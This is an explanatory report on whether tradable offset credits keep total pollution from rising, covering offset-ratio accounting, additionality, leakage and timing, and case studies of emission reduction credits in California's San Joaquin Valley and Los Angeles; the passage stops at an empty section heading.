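# Can tradable offset credits keep total harm from rising under a cap on new activity?

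## How an offset rule is supposed to hold total harm level

An offset credit is a tradable certificate for one unit of harm that somebody has reduced or avoided. It lets its holder cause one unit of the same harm elsewhere. The unit may be a tonne of carbon dioxide, a ton of smog-forming gas or an acre of marsh. Since the 1970s, legislators have written such credits into laws on air pollution, wetlands and the climate, mostly to stop total harm from growing without banning new building. More recently, researchers have looked at similar tools for artificial intelligence. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the power that companies use to run AI models.

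A firm that wants to open a new source of harm must buy credits for an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. If its plant will add 100 tonnes of emissions a year, and the owner of an older plant cuts 100 tonnes and sells the firm the credits, the two plants together emit what the older one emitted before. The offset ratio is the number of credits the firm must surrender for each unit of new harm. At a ratio of 1.2, the firm buys 120 credits for its 100 tonnes, and total emissions should fall by 20 tonnes a year.

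An instrument in the chimney can measure the new plant's emissions, but no instrument records the seller's reduction. That reduction is the gap between what the seller emits and its baseline, the level it would have emitted without the deal. A regulator can only estimate the baseline, which Bushnell (2012), in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, calls the product of a "what-if" exercise.

### The case for trading

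Regulators accept this difficulty because trading can reach the same total at a lower cost. Bushnell gives the example of a European firm that would have to spend €20 to avoid its next tonne of carbon dioxide, while €2 would prevent a tonne from deforestation in Africa. If the firm pays for the African tonne instead of cutting its own, total emissions are the same and the reduction costs €18 less. The saving grows with the spread of costs between sources. Profeta and Daniels conclude in *Design Principles of a Cap and Trade System for Greenhouse Gases* that a market should therefore cover as much of the economy as is politically and administratively feasible.

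Their main evidence is the American acid rain programme, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. Before Congress passed it in 1990, forecasters expected allowances to cost between $579 and $1,935 a ton, but prices were often well below $579. By 2004 emissions were 40% lower than in 1980, and nearly every plant complied. But the programme fixes total emissions, so it provides little evidence about credits earned outside such a scheme.

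Bushnell points out that a single cap over all the sectors concerned would yield the same savings as offsets and avoid the problem of baselines. Offsets are the fallback for sources that a cap cannot cover. The obstacle may be a border, the cost of monitoring millions of small sources such as farms, or an industry with enough influence in the legislature to win an exemption.

### Three designs

Under cap-and-trade, the regulator sets the total harm allowed, issues that many allowances, and requires every covered source to surrender one allowance for each unit of harm. A newcomer must get its allowances from another holder, who must then emit less or buy from a third party. Nobody needs to estimate what a firm would have emitted otherwise, because the firm owes an allowance for every tonne it emits. In Bushnell's terms, the baseline is essentially zero. But the cap limits only the sources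 it covers, and Profeta and Daniels warn that the less of the economy it covers, the more likely emissions are to shift to sectors outside it.

A baseline-and-credit scheme gives each source its own baseline. A firm that stays below its baseline earns credits for the difference, and a firm that exceeds it must buy credits. The sum of the baselines would act as a cap if they were fixed quantities and no new source could get one, but new sources usually can. Bornstein and Bedi observe that each entrant that emits less than the baseline also receives credits, so total emissions can keep rising in a growing economy.

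Emissions can also grow when firms already in the scheme produce more, if their baselines rise with output. For example, a steel mill might have a baseline of 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel but emit only 0.9. If it makes 100 tonnes of steel, it emits 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns 10 credits. If it makes 200 tonnes, it emits 180 and earns 20 credits, which a dirtier mill can use to cover emissions above its own baseline. Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2005), in *Baseline-and-Credit Emission Permit Trading*, describe such a baseline as equivalent to an output subsidy.

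A growth-only rule applies only to new or expanding sources. American air-pollution offsets work this way because they are tied to a permit review that covers large plants when a firm builds or modifies one, as the National Academies explain. The credits often come from what Woerdman and Zeng, in *Electricity production and greenhouse gas emissions trading*, call project-based credit trading, in which a single project earns credits against its own baseline.

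A growth-only rule can let the total rise even if every credit represents a real cut. In a hypothetical region, large plants emit 800 tonnes a year and small workshops emit 200. A new plant adds 100 tonnes and buys 100 credits from an old one, so the total stays at 1,000. Over the next few years, the other old plants add 40 tonnes by running longer hours, which their permits allow. New workshops, each too small for the rule to apply, add another 60. The region now emits 1,100 tonnes, though everyone has followed the rules. Under a cap of 1,000 allowances covering both plants and workshops, the extra 100 tonnes would have required equal cuts elsewhere in the region.

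A growth-only rule works better when its baseline covers a whole sector, as in CORSIA, the offset scheme for international flights. From 2024 to 2035, airlines must offset covered emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, according to *Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)*, a page by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. If covered flights emitted 100 units in 2019 and emit 120 in a later year, airlines must buy 35 credits. With perfect credits, net emissions stay at 85 units however much people fly. But operators that emit no more than 10,000 tonnes a year don't have to monitor their emissions, and in the early phases the offset requirement applies only to flights between certain states. The campaign group T&E estimates that CORSIA will cover just 26% of EU aviation's carbon dioxide by 2035. T&E is a critic of the scheme, but some low figure follows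 from the design, because airlines don't have to offset emissions below the baseline.

Many real schemes combine a cap with offset credits. Profeta and Daniels describe bills that cap the main industries and let farms or households outside the cap earn credits, which capped firms may use in place of allowances. Each credit used lets capped firms emit one more unit, so total emissions are held level only to the extent that the credits represent real reductions outside the cap.

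### Four tests of a credit

Whether a credit cancels the harm it permits depends on four things:

- Additionality: the reduction would not have happened without the credit. A factory that had already ordered a cleaner boiler fails this test if it sells the saving.
- Timing: the reduction takes effect when the new harm begins. A developer who fells a wood this spring and plants saplings next year has left a gap of decades.
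- Location: the reduction helps the people or places that the new source harms. Cleaner air fifty miles downwind does nothing for the school beside the new plant.
- Leakage: the harm does not move to somewhere the scheme fails to count. Loggers whom a protected forest shuts out may simply start on the next valley.

The Carbon Offset Guide, an online handbook on carbon credits, defines an additional project as one that would not have gone ahead without the expected revenue from selling credits. A claim of additionality is therefore as much about the applicant's motive as about the quantity of harm avoided. The applicant knows far better than any regulator whether the project would have gone ahead anyway.

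Leakage is easier to find near a project than far from it. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) distinguishes local from global leakage. An assessor can estimate local leakage from data on the surrounding area. Global leakage occurs when a project reduces the supply of timber or beef, for example, and producers elsewhere in the world replace it because demand hasn't changed. Estimating global leakage requires knowing how much production the project displaced and who replaced it.

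### The accounting

Three of the tests fit into one formula; timing needs separate treatment. Let the new activity add E units of harm, and let r be the offset ratio, so that the developer buys r × E credits. Only a share a of these is additional, which leaves a real reduction of r × a × E. A share l of that reduction leaks away, so multiply by (1 − l). What remains happens at the credit site, where one unit is worth w units at the new site. For carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it enters the air, w is 1. For smoke it depends on the wind and on who lives under it. The net change in harm is then

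E × [1 − r × a × (1 − l) × w]

With illustrative values of r = 1.2, a = 0.7, l = 0.1 and w = 0.9, a source that adds 100 units of harm must buy 120 credits. Of these, 84 are additional, about 76 survive leakage, and they are worth about 68 units at the new site. Harm therefore rises by about 32 units, or 0.32E, although on paper it falls by 20. The break-even ratio is 1 / (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.76.

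Changing one figure at a time shows where the shortfall comes from:

| Case | Net change when E = 100 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +32 | 1.76 |
| No leakage (l = 0) | +24 | 1.59 |
| Credit site as good as the new site (w = 1) | +24 | 1.59 |
| Every credit additional (a = 1) | +3 | 1.23 |
| Half as many additional credits (a = 0.35) | +66 | 3.53 |

With these numbers, additionality matters most, and the break-even ratio rises steeply as additionality falls. If none of the credits are additional, even a very high ratio can't keep total harm from rising.

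Ecologists work out offset ratios in much the same way. In *Fifteen operationally important decisions in the planning of biodiversity offsets*, Moilanen and Kotiaho multiply together separate factors for incomplete restoration, leakage, delay, lack of additionality and several other shortfalls. They think a credible ratio could easily be 10 to 1 or more. They concede that several of the factors are partly subjective and therefore open to negotiation, so a developer can argue the ratio down one factor at a time.

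The leakage term may be the hardest to estimate. Globus-Harris and Karney (2026), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, model a whole economy in which credit payments subsidise clean energy. The payments change relative prices throughout the economy, and output of dirty energy can rise or fall. Using plausible figures for the United States, they find that in a large set of cases total emissions fall by less than the credited amount. Under some conditions emissions rise even though every project is real and additional, which would make l greater than 1 in the notation used here. Credits can also understate the reduction. Owners of wind turbines that would have existed anyway, and so earn no recognised reduction, may respond to a higher credit price by cutting maintenance downtime and generating more. These results come from a theoretical model, so they show what can happen but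 not how often it does.

### What a delay costs

None of the quantities in the formula has a date. Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes a year from year zero and its offset, which works perfectly, starts in year five. By then the plant has emitted 500 tonnes that no offset covers. From year five on, one-for-one offsets cancel each year's new 100 tonnes but not the earlier 500, which remain in the total permanently.

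A higher ratio can eventually clear the debt. In *A method for calculating minimum biodiversity offset multipliers accounting for time discounting*, Laitila, Moilanen and Pouzols discount future gains at a constant yearly rate d. If the loss is immediate and permanent, and the gain is equally large and permanent but starts t years late, the lowest acceptable ratio is (1 + d)^t. A five-year delay at 5% gives about 1.28. For the plant above, that ratio produces a surplus reduction of about 28 tonnes a year from year five, enough to clear the 500-tonne debt in about eighteen years. Whether this counts as repair depends on the harm. Carbon dioxide builds up, so a later surplus can bring the accumulated amount back down, but cleaner air two decades later does nothing for people who breathed the smoke in years zero to four.

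The reduction must also last as long as the harm, a condition known as permanence. In a worked example by Laitila and colleagues, the damage is permanent but the offset runs only from year five to year twenty. At a 5% discount rate, the loss is worth 21.0 units and the gain 8.9, so each unit of damage needs 2.4 units of offset. For carbon, Groom and Venmans (2021) multiply the value of an ideal tonne by separate correction factors for delay, impermanence and the risk of failure. LSE's *The social value of offsets*, which summarises their later paper in *Nature*, gives a rule of thumb that storing 2.5 tonnes for 50 years compensates for emitting one tonne. This rule balances the value of the damage, but when the stored carbon escapes after 50 years, the original tonne is still in the air.

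A simpler remedy is to make the reduction before the new harm begins. Under the U.S. Code's *Permit requirements* for polluted areas, the owner of a new factory must obtain the offsets by the time the factory starts operating. Moilanen and Kotiaho note that a habitat bank, which builds up restored habitat before anyone needs it, removes the need for time discounting.

### Why buyer and seller both like a generous baseline

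Buyers of offset credits have less reason to check quality than buyers in most markets, who have to live with what they buy. A credit permits the same emissions whether or not it represents a real reduction elsewhere.

Suppose a seller would have emitted 100 tonnes and cuts to 80, at a cost of €400. With an accurate baseline, it earns 20 credits and must charge €20 each to cover its costs. If the regulator accepts a baseline of 150, the same cut earns 70 credits. The seller can sell them for €10 each, half the earlier price, and take in €700, for a profit of €300. The buyer then emits 70 tonnes against a real reduction of 20, so total harm rises by 50 tonnes, and the people who bear it were not party to the deal. Verification is the usual safeguard, and the Carbon Offset Guide recommends it because developers have an incentive to report whatever data produce the most credits.

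Baselines can be too high even if sellers don't lie. Bushnell distinguishes two ways this happens. In moral hazard, firms act to raise their own baselines, for instance by delaying a clean investment until someone will pay for it. In adverse selection, the regulator's estimates are right on average but wrong for individual firms. Firms whose true baselines are below the estimate can sell credits with little or no effort, so they join, while firms whose true baselines are above it stay out. The cheapest credits therefore tend to represent the smallest real reductions. When demand is small, *a* in the formula may be far below the sector average, and it may rise only after buyers have used up the credits that take little or no effort to produce.

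Bushnell describes a case that critics of offsets tend to overlook, in which a regulator overestimates an entire sector's baseline because the sector is getting cleaner faster than anyone expected. Many of the sector's credits will then be non-additional, so total emissions will be higher than they would have been without the offsets, but they can still end up below the forecast used to set the cap. Whether the scheme "held the total" then depends on whether one compares emissions with that forecast or with their level without offsets.

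Setting a baseline too low does much less damage than setting it too high. Firms sell fewer credits, or have to cut more than they get credit for, and the offset market adds no harm of its own. This is the argument for setting baselines low on purpose. California requires "conservative" baselines, which are more likely than not to understate the reduction, according to IEMAC (2022), the committee that advises the state on its carbon market. Low baselines make some genuine projects unprofitable, which loses part of the cost saving. Where a cap exists, the regulator can instead estimate the excess emissions that offsets will cause and lower the cap by that amount in advance, as Bushnell mentions in a footnote. A growth-only rule has no cap to lower, so the regulator has to raise the offset ratio, and only new sources pay for the increase.

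## Offsets for new factories in polluted areas of the United States

In the mid-1970s, the air in many American cities was still dirtier than federal standards allowed. Under a strict reading of the Clean Air Act, no large factory could open there, because its emissions would make the violation worse. In December 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that a new plant could open if its owner controlled its emissions as tightly as possible and obtained cuts at existing plants that more than offset the remaining emissions. Congress wrote the idea into section 173 of the Act the next year. The section still governs large new plants in "nonattainment areas", the places that violate a federal air standard.

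Regulators call these offset credits emission reduction credits. Each represents a permanent cut in emissions, measured in tons per year. A factory that surrenders 60 tons of credits can therefore keep emitting every year without buying more.

### From application to permit

The San Joaquin Valley, a farming and oil region in central California, has some of the worst air in the country and an unusually well-documented credit system. The California Air Resources Board's *Review of the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District Emission Reduction* (2020), an audit by the state regulator, describes the rules and how the local regulator ("the District") applied them.

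The District first calculates the most the new plant could emit under its permit. For nitrogen oxides (NOx) and volatile organic compounds (VOC), the two ingredients of ozone smog, it requires offsets starting at 10 tons a year. Federal law sets a higher threshold where ozone pollution is less severe.

Next, the owner must use control technology to limit the factory's emissions. Federal law requires the "lowest achievable emission rate", and California's districts apply a similar standard called "best available control technology". In the Valley, the owner must at least match any control that has worked on the same type of equipment anywhere. The District can require a stricter control, even one nobody has used before, if it is feasible and cost-effective. The owner needs offsets only for the emissions that remain.

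The offset ratio depends on how bad the local ozone is. The Clean Air Act sets it at 1.1 in "marginal" areas, 1.15 in "moderate" areas, 1.2 in "serious" areas, 1.3 in "severe" areas and 1.5 in "extreme" areas such as the Valley.

Finally, the owner has to find the credits. A company that cuts its emissions can apply to bank the reduction, and the District compares its new emissions with a baseline, usually the last two years of operation. The District keeps 10% of the cut for cleaner air and issues a certificate for the rest, which the company can save, use or sell. To qualify, a reduction must be:

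- Real: actual emissions fell, and not just the amount the permit allowed.
- Quantifiable: the District can calculate the cut from operating records and tests.
- Surplus: the cut goes beyond what any law, rule or clean-air plan already required.
- Permanent and enforceable: a permit condition locks in the cut, or the owner gives up the permit.

Even plants that need offsets may not have to cover all of their growth in emissions. The District requires offsets only for emissions above the threshold, so a plant that emits 12 tons when the threshold is 10 may have to cover only 2, while other districts would make it cover all 12. The District also measures growth at well-controlled plants from what the old permit allowed, while federal rules measure it from what the plant actually emitted. If a plant with a permit for 100 tons has been emitting 60, and its new permit allows 110, the increase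 is 10 tons under the District's method and 50 under the federal one.

### Surplus is not the same as additional

An applicant doesn't have to show why its emissions fell. A factory that closes because it is losing money can bank the reduction, just as one that installs an expensive filter can. The reduction from the closure counts as surplus because no rule required it, but it would have happened without the credit, so it is not additional. This matters in the Valley because most credits there come from closing a plant or a process.

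Until 1989, EPA let a company use the reduction from a closed plant only to offset a replacement for that plant's production, according to EPA's *Revision to the South Coast Air Quality Management District Portion* (2012). Industry argued that this limit encouraged owners to keep old plants running to avoid losing their credits, and local regulators wanted more say over growth. Environmental groups replied that owners of plants near the end of their lives would collect large "paper" credits. EPA relaxed the limit for areas with an approved plan for meeting the air standards, reasoning that such a plan had already shown that the air would get clean enough.

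Closures also raise the problem of leakage. The District doesn't issue credits for closing a petrol station, because drivers will fill up at the next one. But it did issue credits for closing cotton gins, which separate cotton fibre from seed, and some of those had another gin within a few miles. The District justified this by saying that cotton was declining in the Valley. The California Air Resources Board agreed about the decline but found that the District hadn't explained how this ruled out a shift to neighbouring gins. The decline also casts doubt on additionality, since gins in a shrinking industry are likely to close with or without credits.

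### Should an old credit shrink?

With banking, the reduction comes before the new harm, so there is no timing lag. But a credit can stay in the bank for decades while the rules change. By 2018, 85% of the NOx credits and 89% of the VOC credits left in the Valley's bank came from cuts made more than 20 years earlier.

The Board's audit gives the example of a boiler that emits 1 ton of NOx a year at a concentration of 30 parts per million. The owner shuts it down and banks 1 ton (leaving aside the 10% deduction). Ten years later, the District limits all boilers to 15 parts per million. The old boiler would have had to halve its emissions if it were still running, so the closure now prevents only half a ton a year. Under federal rules the credit shrinks to half a ton when somebody uses it, but in the Valley it kept its full value permanently.

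The federal approach, known as discounting at time of use, keeps the baseline up to date and prevents double counting. For example, if a clean-air plan already relies on a stricter boiler rule to reduce pollution, an undiscounted credit lets a new factory use part of the same reduction to offset its own emissions.

The case against discounting is that it gives companies less reason to modernise early. In a 1993 letter to EPA, the California Air Resources Board itself argued that no sensible company would buy a credit that might become worthless at an unpredictable date. Companies therefore couldn't count on selling their reductions. A credit that later shrinks to nothing is a poor reward for an owner who cuts pollution ten years before the law requires it. But the benefit of that early cut is ten years of cleaner air, which doesn't justify a permanent right to emit after the law would have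 forced the same cut.

The difference between the two methods became very large. In August 2019, the Valley's bank held nearly 11 million pounds of NOx credits, or about 5,500 tons a year. The District had estimated in 2016 that its NOx credits would be worth about 18% of their face value after discounting. At that rate, a factory adding 100 tons at a ratio of 1.5 would surrender 150 tons of credits that represented only 27 tons of surplus reduction. By the formula in the previous section, the ratio would have to be about 5.6 to break even, assuming no other losses.

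### The annual test in the San Joaquin Valley

Federal law lets a local programme differ from the national rules if it is at least as strict overall. EPA therefore approved the Valley's undiscounted credits on condition that the District prove each year that its system matched the federal one. Tracking began in August 2001, with two tests for each pollutant. The first compared the quantity of offsets the District required with the quantity federal rules would have required. The second compared that federal quantity with the discounted reductions the District could show. In both tests, the District could carry forward a surplus from earlier years.

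At first the District required offsets from smaller plants than federal law did, which gave it an advantage. It lost most of that advantage in 2010, when EPA reclassified the Valley from "severe" to "extreme" for ozone and the federal thresholds fell to the District's level. In the year to August 2019, the District required 43.3 tons of VOC offsets where federal rules would have required 69.5. It passed the quantity test only because it had 733.4 tons left over from earlier years.

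Under the second test, a factory could use an old credit at full face value, and the District, not the company, had to find other reductions to make up for what discounting removed. Its two main sources were "orphan shutdowns", which were plants that had closed without anyone claiming a credit, and electrification projects, which replaced diesel engines on farm irrigation pumps with electric motors. Between 2010 and 2018, these supplied 75% of the NOx reductions in the test and half of the VOC reductions.

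By 2016, staff at the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District were exploring ways to avoid failing the test for NOx, according to the district's *Draft Staff Report* (2016).

### The Earthworks report and the state audit

In November 2018, the environmental group Earthworks published a study of the Valley's credits, and a coalition of local groups sent the study to the state regulator with a request for an audit. According to the Central Valley Air Quality Coalition's *Emission Reduction Credit Banking in the San Joaquin Valley* (2019), the study's cases covered about a third of the credits in the VOC bank and half of those in a separate greenhouse gas bank. Earthworks concluded that many of the credits were invalid because the owners had applied too late or existing rules had already required the reductions.

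In 1987, before one air district covered the whole Valley, Kern County's regulator issued one of the disputed credits, for 2,202 tons of VOC a year, to a refinery that had installed a boiler on one of its units. It did so despite objections from EPA and the state regulator that the reduction was ten years old and that the area's clean-air plan already counted it. The amount matches the six tons a day that KVPR's *Following Scathing Report, Air District’s Emissions Banking Program Faces Scrutiny* reported for a Bakersfield refinery that had been idle since 2008.

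The California Air Resources Board examined 52 credit projects, including all those in the Earthworks report and others that it picked at random to cover a range of places, industries and dates.

| Problem | Projects affected, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Records too thin to check the calculation | 27 |
| Application more than 180 days after emissions stopped | 15 |
| Pollution may have moved to another site | 10 |
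| Unclear whether the whole cut was surplus | 4 |

These figures aren't failure rates for all 1,358 projects in the bank, because Earthworks picked some of the cases for their problems. The District also disputed the second row. It counted the 180 days from when the owner surrendered the permit, while the Board counted from when emissions stopped. The choice of start date can affect a credit's size as well as its validity, because an owner who applies late may claim the emissions of the plant's normal working years even though the plant has since stood idle.

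One of the four projects in the last row shows how quickly a credit can lose most of its value. An oil mill closed its seed-processing equipment and applied for credits in July 2000, two months after EPA had proposed a stricter standard for such mills. The District issued the VOC credit in March 2001 without a discount, and EPA made the standard final in April. Under federal rules, the credit would have lost roughly 80% of its value within weeks.

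The audit found larger errors in the reductions that the District itself had claimed for the annual test. In 2011, the District claimed 525.8 tons of VOC a year from a closed petroleum storage site. The tanks had stood idle since 2001, and the site's permit had capped its VOC emissions at 50 tons. The Board concluded that the District should have claimed zero, or 25 tons at most. By 2018, the District had used 320.1 of the claimed tons to pass the test.

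The irrigation pumps mattered even more for NOx. The District had claimed reductions of 1,210.7 tons a year from 919 engines, more than half of the NOx reductions it used in the test from 2001 to 2018. It assumed every diesel engine ran at full power, while state guidelines assumed 65%. For a random sample of ten engines, the District had claimed 13.5 tons and the Board calculated 8.5. If the same error applied to all 919 engines, the District overcounted by at least 424 tons. Correcting that would have used up its entire spare NOx balance for 2019, which was 408 tons.

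The Board was also concerned that nothing in the scheme stopped farmers from switching their pumps back to diesel once it expired at the end of 2015. At least six of the ten sampled engines also appeared to have received money from a state programme whose law forbids using the reductions as offsets. The District replied that it had claimed only the share of the reductions left to it under a 2005 settlement over electricity rates. The Board disagreed, although it found no sign that the clean-air plan had counted the same reductions.

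### The District's defence

In a letter printed with the audit, the District's director, Samir Sheikh, wrote that credits do not excuse a company from any other rule. A new plant must first install the best pollution controls and show that it won't endanger the health of people nearby. The clean-air plan also allows for industrial growth, and the District must find enough cuts elsewhere to still meet the standards. Sheikh added that the Valley's strict rules make new credits very hard to earn, and that without credits, hospitals and wastewater plants might not get permits. In his view, the disputes over deadlines and surplus concerned local rules that went beyond state and federal law.

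Other evidence supports parts of this defence. The Board looked at 30 building permits and found that the District generally followed its rules when it applied offsets, although the records for 21 of the permits were incomplete. The District had also never counted the strict controls it required on smaller plants in the annual test, although its rules allowed it to.

The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's strongest evidence is that NOx from the factories and other stationary sources it regulates has fallen by more than 94% over several decades, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Offset Equivalency Report* (2025). Total harm therefore did not rise, at least for NOx. But the District has also adopted more than 670 rules that limit emissions directly, so the fall is weak evidence that the credits worked. Dave Warner, the District's deputy head, told KVPR that credits help to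 reduce emissions but that he couldn't produce data on their specific effect, because they are one part of a larger permit programme. Weak credits could have let new plants emit more than they should have while the direct rules reduced the total.

### What changed after the audit

On 17 September 2020, the District's board provisionally removed the orphan shutdowns and irrigation pumps from the annual test. Without them, the system failed the test of discounted value for both NOx and VOC. From that day, large new plants and large expansions had to supply credits that were still surplus when their permits were issued.

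The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *Offset Equivalency Report, August 2019* (2020) shows that the results of the other test changed too. After the District corrected its earlier entries, the VOC balance went from a surplus of 707.2 tons to a shortfall of 2,128.4 tons, and the NOx surplus fell from 4,313.9 tons to 353.1 tons. The District had reported no failures in 19 years, but within six months of the audit it reported failing both tests for VOC and one for NOx.

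In a complaint, the Central Valley Air Quality Coalition (2023) accused the District of allowing deficits in discounted value of at least 408 tons of NOx and 1,428 tons of VOC a year. The District had reported these same amounts as surpluses in 2019, so the groups were in effect counting its whole claimed surplus as a deficit. This is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, but the District had itself stopped relying on the two main sources of the reductions behind that surplus.

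The District amended its rule in April 2023. As of November 2025, it applied the federal offset rules directly to NOx and VOC, with no equivalence test. It still runs its own system for soot, dust and sulphur oxides. For each large project, it must show that the offsets match the federal requirement and refuse the permit if they don't. It counts a credit towards its balance only once the company has built what the permit allowed. When Frito-Lay cancelled a planned line for fried onion snacks, for example, the District took 3.3 tons of particle reductions off its balance. The District still leaves orphan shutdowns out of the calculation because it hasn't finished a public process on how to measure them.

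### District accounts in Los Angeles

The South Coast district, which covers Los Angeles, uses the same idea of overall equivalence in another way. It exempts some large plants from buying offsets, and its rules have let it supply offsets to certain "priority" projects. Under its Rule 1315, the district keeps accounts for each pollutant. It credits reductions that meet the federal criteria and debits the emissions it covers for exempt and priority projects. As long as the accounts hold enough credits, the programme as a whole provides the offsets that federal law would have required from those plants.

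EPA approved Rule 1315 in 2012 over the objections of environmental groups. The main dispute was about credits from plants that had closed before the "base year", the year from which a clean-air plan measures progress. The plan's starting figure excludes those plants' emissions. If a new factory later uses their credits, it adds emissions that the plan doesn't account for, unless the forecast includes them as growth.

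For coarse particles, EPA found that they had. Sources covered by the permit programme emitted 14.5 tons a day in 1997, and the plan allowed for 17.6 in 2010 and 20.4 in 2020. That left room for an extra 3.1 tons a day in 2010 and 5.9 in 2020, while the district expected demand for offsets to be only about 0.23 tons a day. The groups also argued that the plan was invalid because the area had missed its 2006 deadline for meeting the particle standard. EPA replied that it had approved the plan in 2005 and never found it deficient, and that the district's data showed no violation since 2008.

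Under EPA's reasoning, the legal test does not require emissions to stay level. The plan let particles from these sources rise by about 40% between 1997 and 2020, provided that the region as a whole still met the air standard. In 1989, EPA had similarly described the essence of the offset requirement as allowing a new source to open where its presence is consistent with progress towards clean air. A credit can satisfy that test even if factory emissions rise, because cuts elsewhere, such as from cars, make room for the increase.

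South Coast also handles ageing credits differently from the Valley. It reduces credits when it issues them, not when somebody uses them, and limits them to what the old plant would have emitted with the best available controls. If a boiler emits 1 ton a year and the best controls would have cut that to 0.3 tons, its owner gets a credit for 0.3 tons. Much less of the credit then comes from cuts that later rules would have required anyway. Buyers know what they own, which answers the objection about incentives, but owners of dirty old equipment earn much less for closing it.

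### What the price of a credit reveals

*Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?* (2020), by Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker, uses the prices that companies paid for offsets in many local markets to examine whether American air-pollution rules are strict enough. They argue that the price is roughly the cost of cutting one more ton of pollution, because an existing plant won't sell a credit for less than the cut costs it and a new plant won't pay more than it would cost to avoid the emissions itself. They then compare the prices with air-quality models' estimates of the damage that a ton does in each place, mostly to people's health.

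In most of the markets, the estimated damage per ton of pollution was many times the offset price. Stricter limits there would therefore benefit society, because cutting another ton would cost far less than the harm it prevented. In at least one market, however, the price was higher than the estimated damage.

This is evidence about how strict the rules are, and it doesn't show whether each credit represents a real cut. But non-additional credits cost so little to supply that a large number of them would push the price of credits below the cost of a real cut. The gap that Shapiro and Walker found could therefore reflect weak credits as well as lenient limits, though it is so wide in most places that this probably wouldn't reverse their conclusion.

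### Generators at data centres

A data centre that burns diesel or gas on site is regulated like any other stationary source, and whether it needs offsets depends mainly on how much its permit lets it emit. For example, a site in the San Joaquin Valley might have 50 backup diesel generators of 4,000 horsepower each, which emit 5 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour. If the permit allows each generator to run at full power for 100 hours a year, the site could emit about 110 tons a year, far above the 10-ton threshold. At an offset ratio of 1.5, the owner would need about 165 tons of credits to cover all of its emissions.

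The owner could instead install exhaust controls that cut the rate to 0.5 grams and accept a permit that limits each generator to 80 hours. The site could then emit at most 8.8 tons a year and would need no offsets. Local rules can also exempt emergency equipment. The controls account for most of the reduction, so the threshold has done some good, but ten such sites could together emit up to 88 tons a year that no credit covers. A data centre that generates its main power from gas is less able to avoid offsets this way, because it can't promise to switch its turbines off for most of the year.

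## Pollution trading in Los Angeles and the problem of place

The offsets in the previous section apply only when a firm builds or expands a plant. During the 1990s, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD) in Los Angeles let existing plants trade as well. Its Rule 1610 of 1993 allowed a company to scrap old cars instead of installing pollution controls at its own site. RECLAIM, which opened in 1994, was a cap-and-trade market in NOx and sulphur oxides for hundreds of power stations, refineries and factories. In both schemes, a ton generally counted the same wherever in the region it was emitted, although people living beside a refinery breathe more of its pollution than people thirty miles away.

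### How a scrapped car became a credit

A company needed the district's approval to act as a scrapper, and then it bought old cars from their owners. The conditions appear in AVAQMD's *Rule 1610. Old-Vehicle Scrapping* (1993), the version that the neighbouring Antelope Valley district took over. The car had to be a 1981 model or older, with two years of registration in the region, and it had to reach the scrapyard under its own power. The scrapyard destroyed the body and disabled the engine. The district then issued credits for several pollutants, using this formula for each:

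credit = 3 × (scrapped car's emissions per mile − replacement's emissions per mile) × miles per year ÷ 1.2

The 3 is the number of years the district assumed the car would otherwise have stayed on the road. The subtraction accounts for the owner's replacement car, which the district assumed would be average. Dividing by 1.2 makes the credits smaller than the estimated reduction in pollution, which leaves a margin for cleaner air when a plant uses them instead of controls.

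The district assumed that a car built before 1972 emitted 12.4 grams of VOC a mile, compared with 1.8 for its replacement, and was driven 4,900 miles a year. The difference comes to about 342 pounds over three years, or 285 after the discount. A car from 1975 to 1981 earned only 80 pounds of credit. To cover ten tons of VOC, a plant could scrap about 70 of the oldest cars or 250 of the newer ones.

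The oil company Unocal received approval to scrap cars in May 1993 and planned to buy them through its refinery in Wilmington, near the port. Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal Receives Certification in Clean Air Program* (1993) reports that the company estimated scrapping would reduce emissions by 20% more than modifying a plant. This matches the 1.2 in the formula, so the accuracy of the claim depended on the district's assumptions about the cars.

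### Tanker vapours in exchange for car exhaust

Loading oil or petrol into a tanker pushes vapour out of the ship's tanks. The vapour contains VOCs, including benzene, which causes cancer. The district's Rule 1142, in force since 1992, required tankers to cut these vapours by at least 95% or keep them below a fixed limit. *What is Good for the Market, Can be Bad for the Health* (Razon, 1999) recounts that the district let five oil companies use car credits instead of installing vapour recovery equipment. Three of the companies' terminals were in Wilmington and San Pedro, where most residents are Latino.

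The companies replied that the region had cleaner air. Even if it did, the scrapped cars had driven all over a basin of 6,600 square miles, so removing them helped each neighbourhood only a little, while the vapours stayed concentrated around the docks. The exchange may be reasonable for smog, because ozone forms over several hours as the wind carries its ingredients across the basin. But benzene does most harm close to where it escapes. The credits counted pounds of VOC, without adjusting for how toxic the compounds were or who breathed them.

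In July 1997, the environmental group Communities for a Better Environment (CBE) filed a civil rights complaint with EPA. Razon describes it as the first use of civil rights law to challenge who bears the pollution under emissions trading. CBE's legal director and three co-authors later set out the case against the Los Angeles schemes in *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (Drury, Belliveau, Kuhn and colleagues, 1999). They call the schemes a "failed experiment" in the subtitle. They wrote as a party to the dispute, but the geographic facts at its centre were not in doubt.

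It is less clear how much the companies saved. Razon cites a CBE memo that puts their spending on credits at $4.4 million and the cost of the equipment at $5 million. If both figures are totals, the companies saved about $600,000 by buying credits instead of installing the equipment. But Razon elsewhere gives $5 million as the cost for each company. In that case, equipment for all five would have cost $25 million, and they saved over $20 million.

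CBE also sued the companies under the Clean Air Act. Rule 1142 was part of the federally approved clean-air plan and Rule 1610 was not, so the district was in effect waiving a federal requirement in return for credits that EPA didn't recognise. Razon also argues that Rule 1610's wording prohibited the exchange. This argument is weaker, because the rule forbade using credits to cover increases from *removing* controls but expressly allowed them as an alternative to some controls with future deadlines. By 1999, one company had signed a consent decree, the suits against two others had been dismissed, and two suits were still pending.

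### The dispute over the cars' emissions

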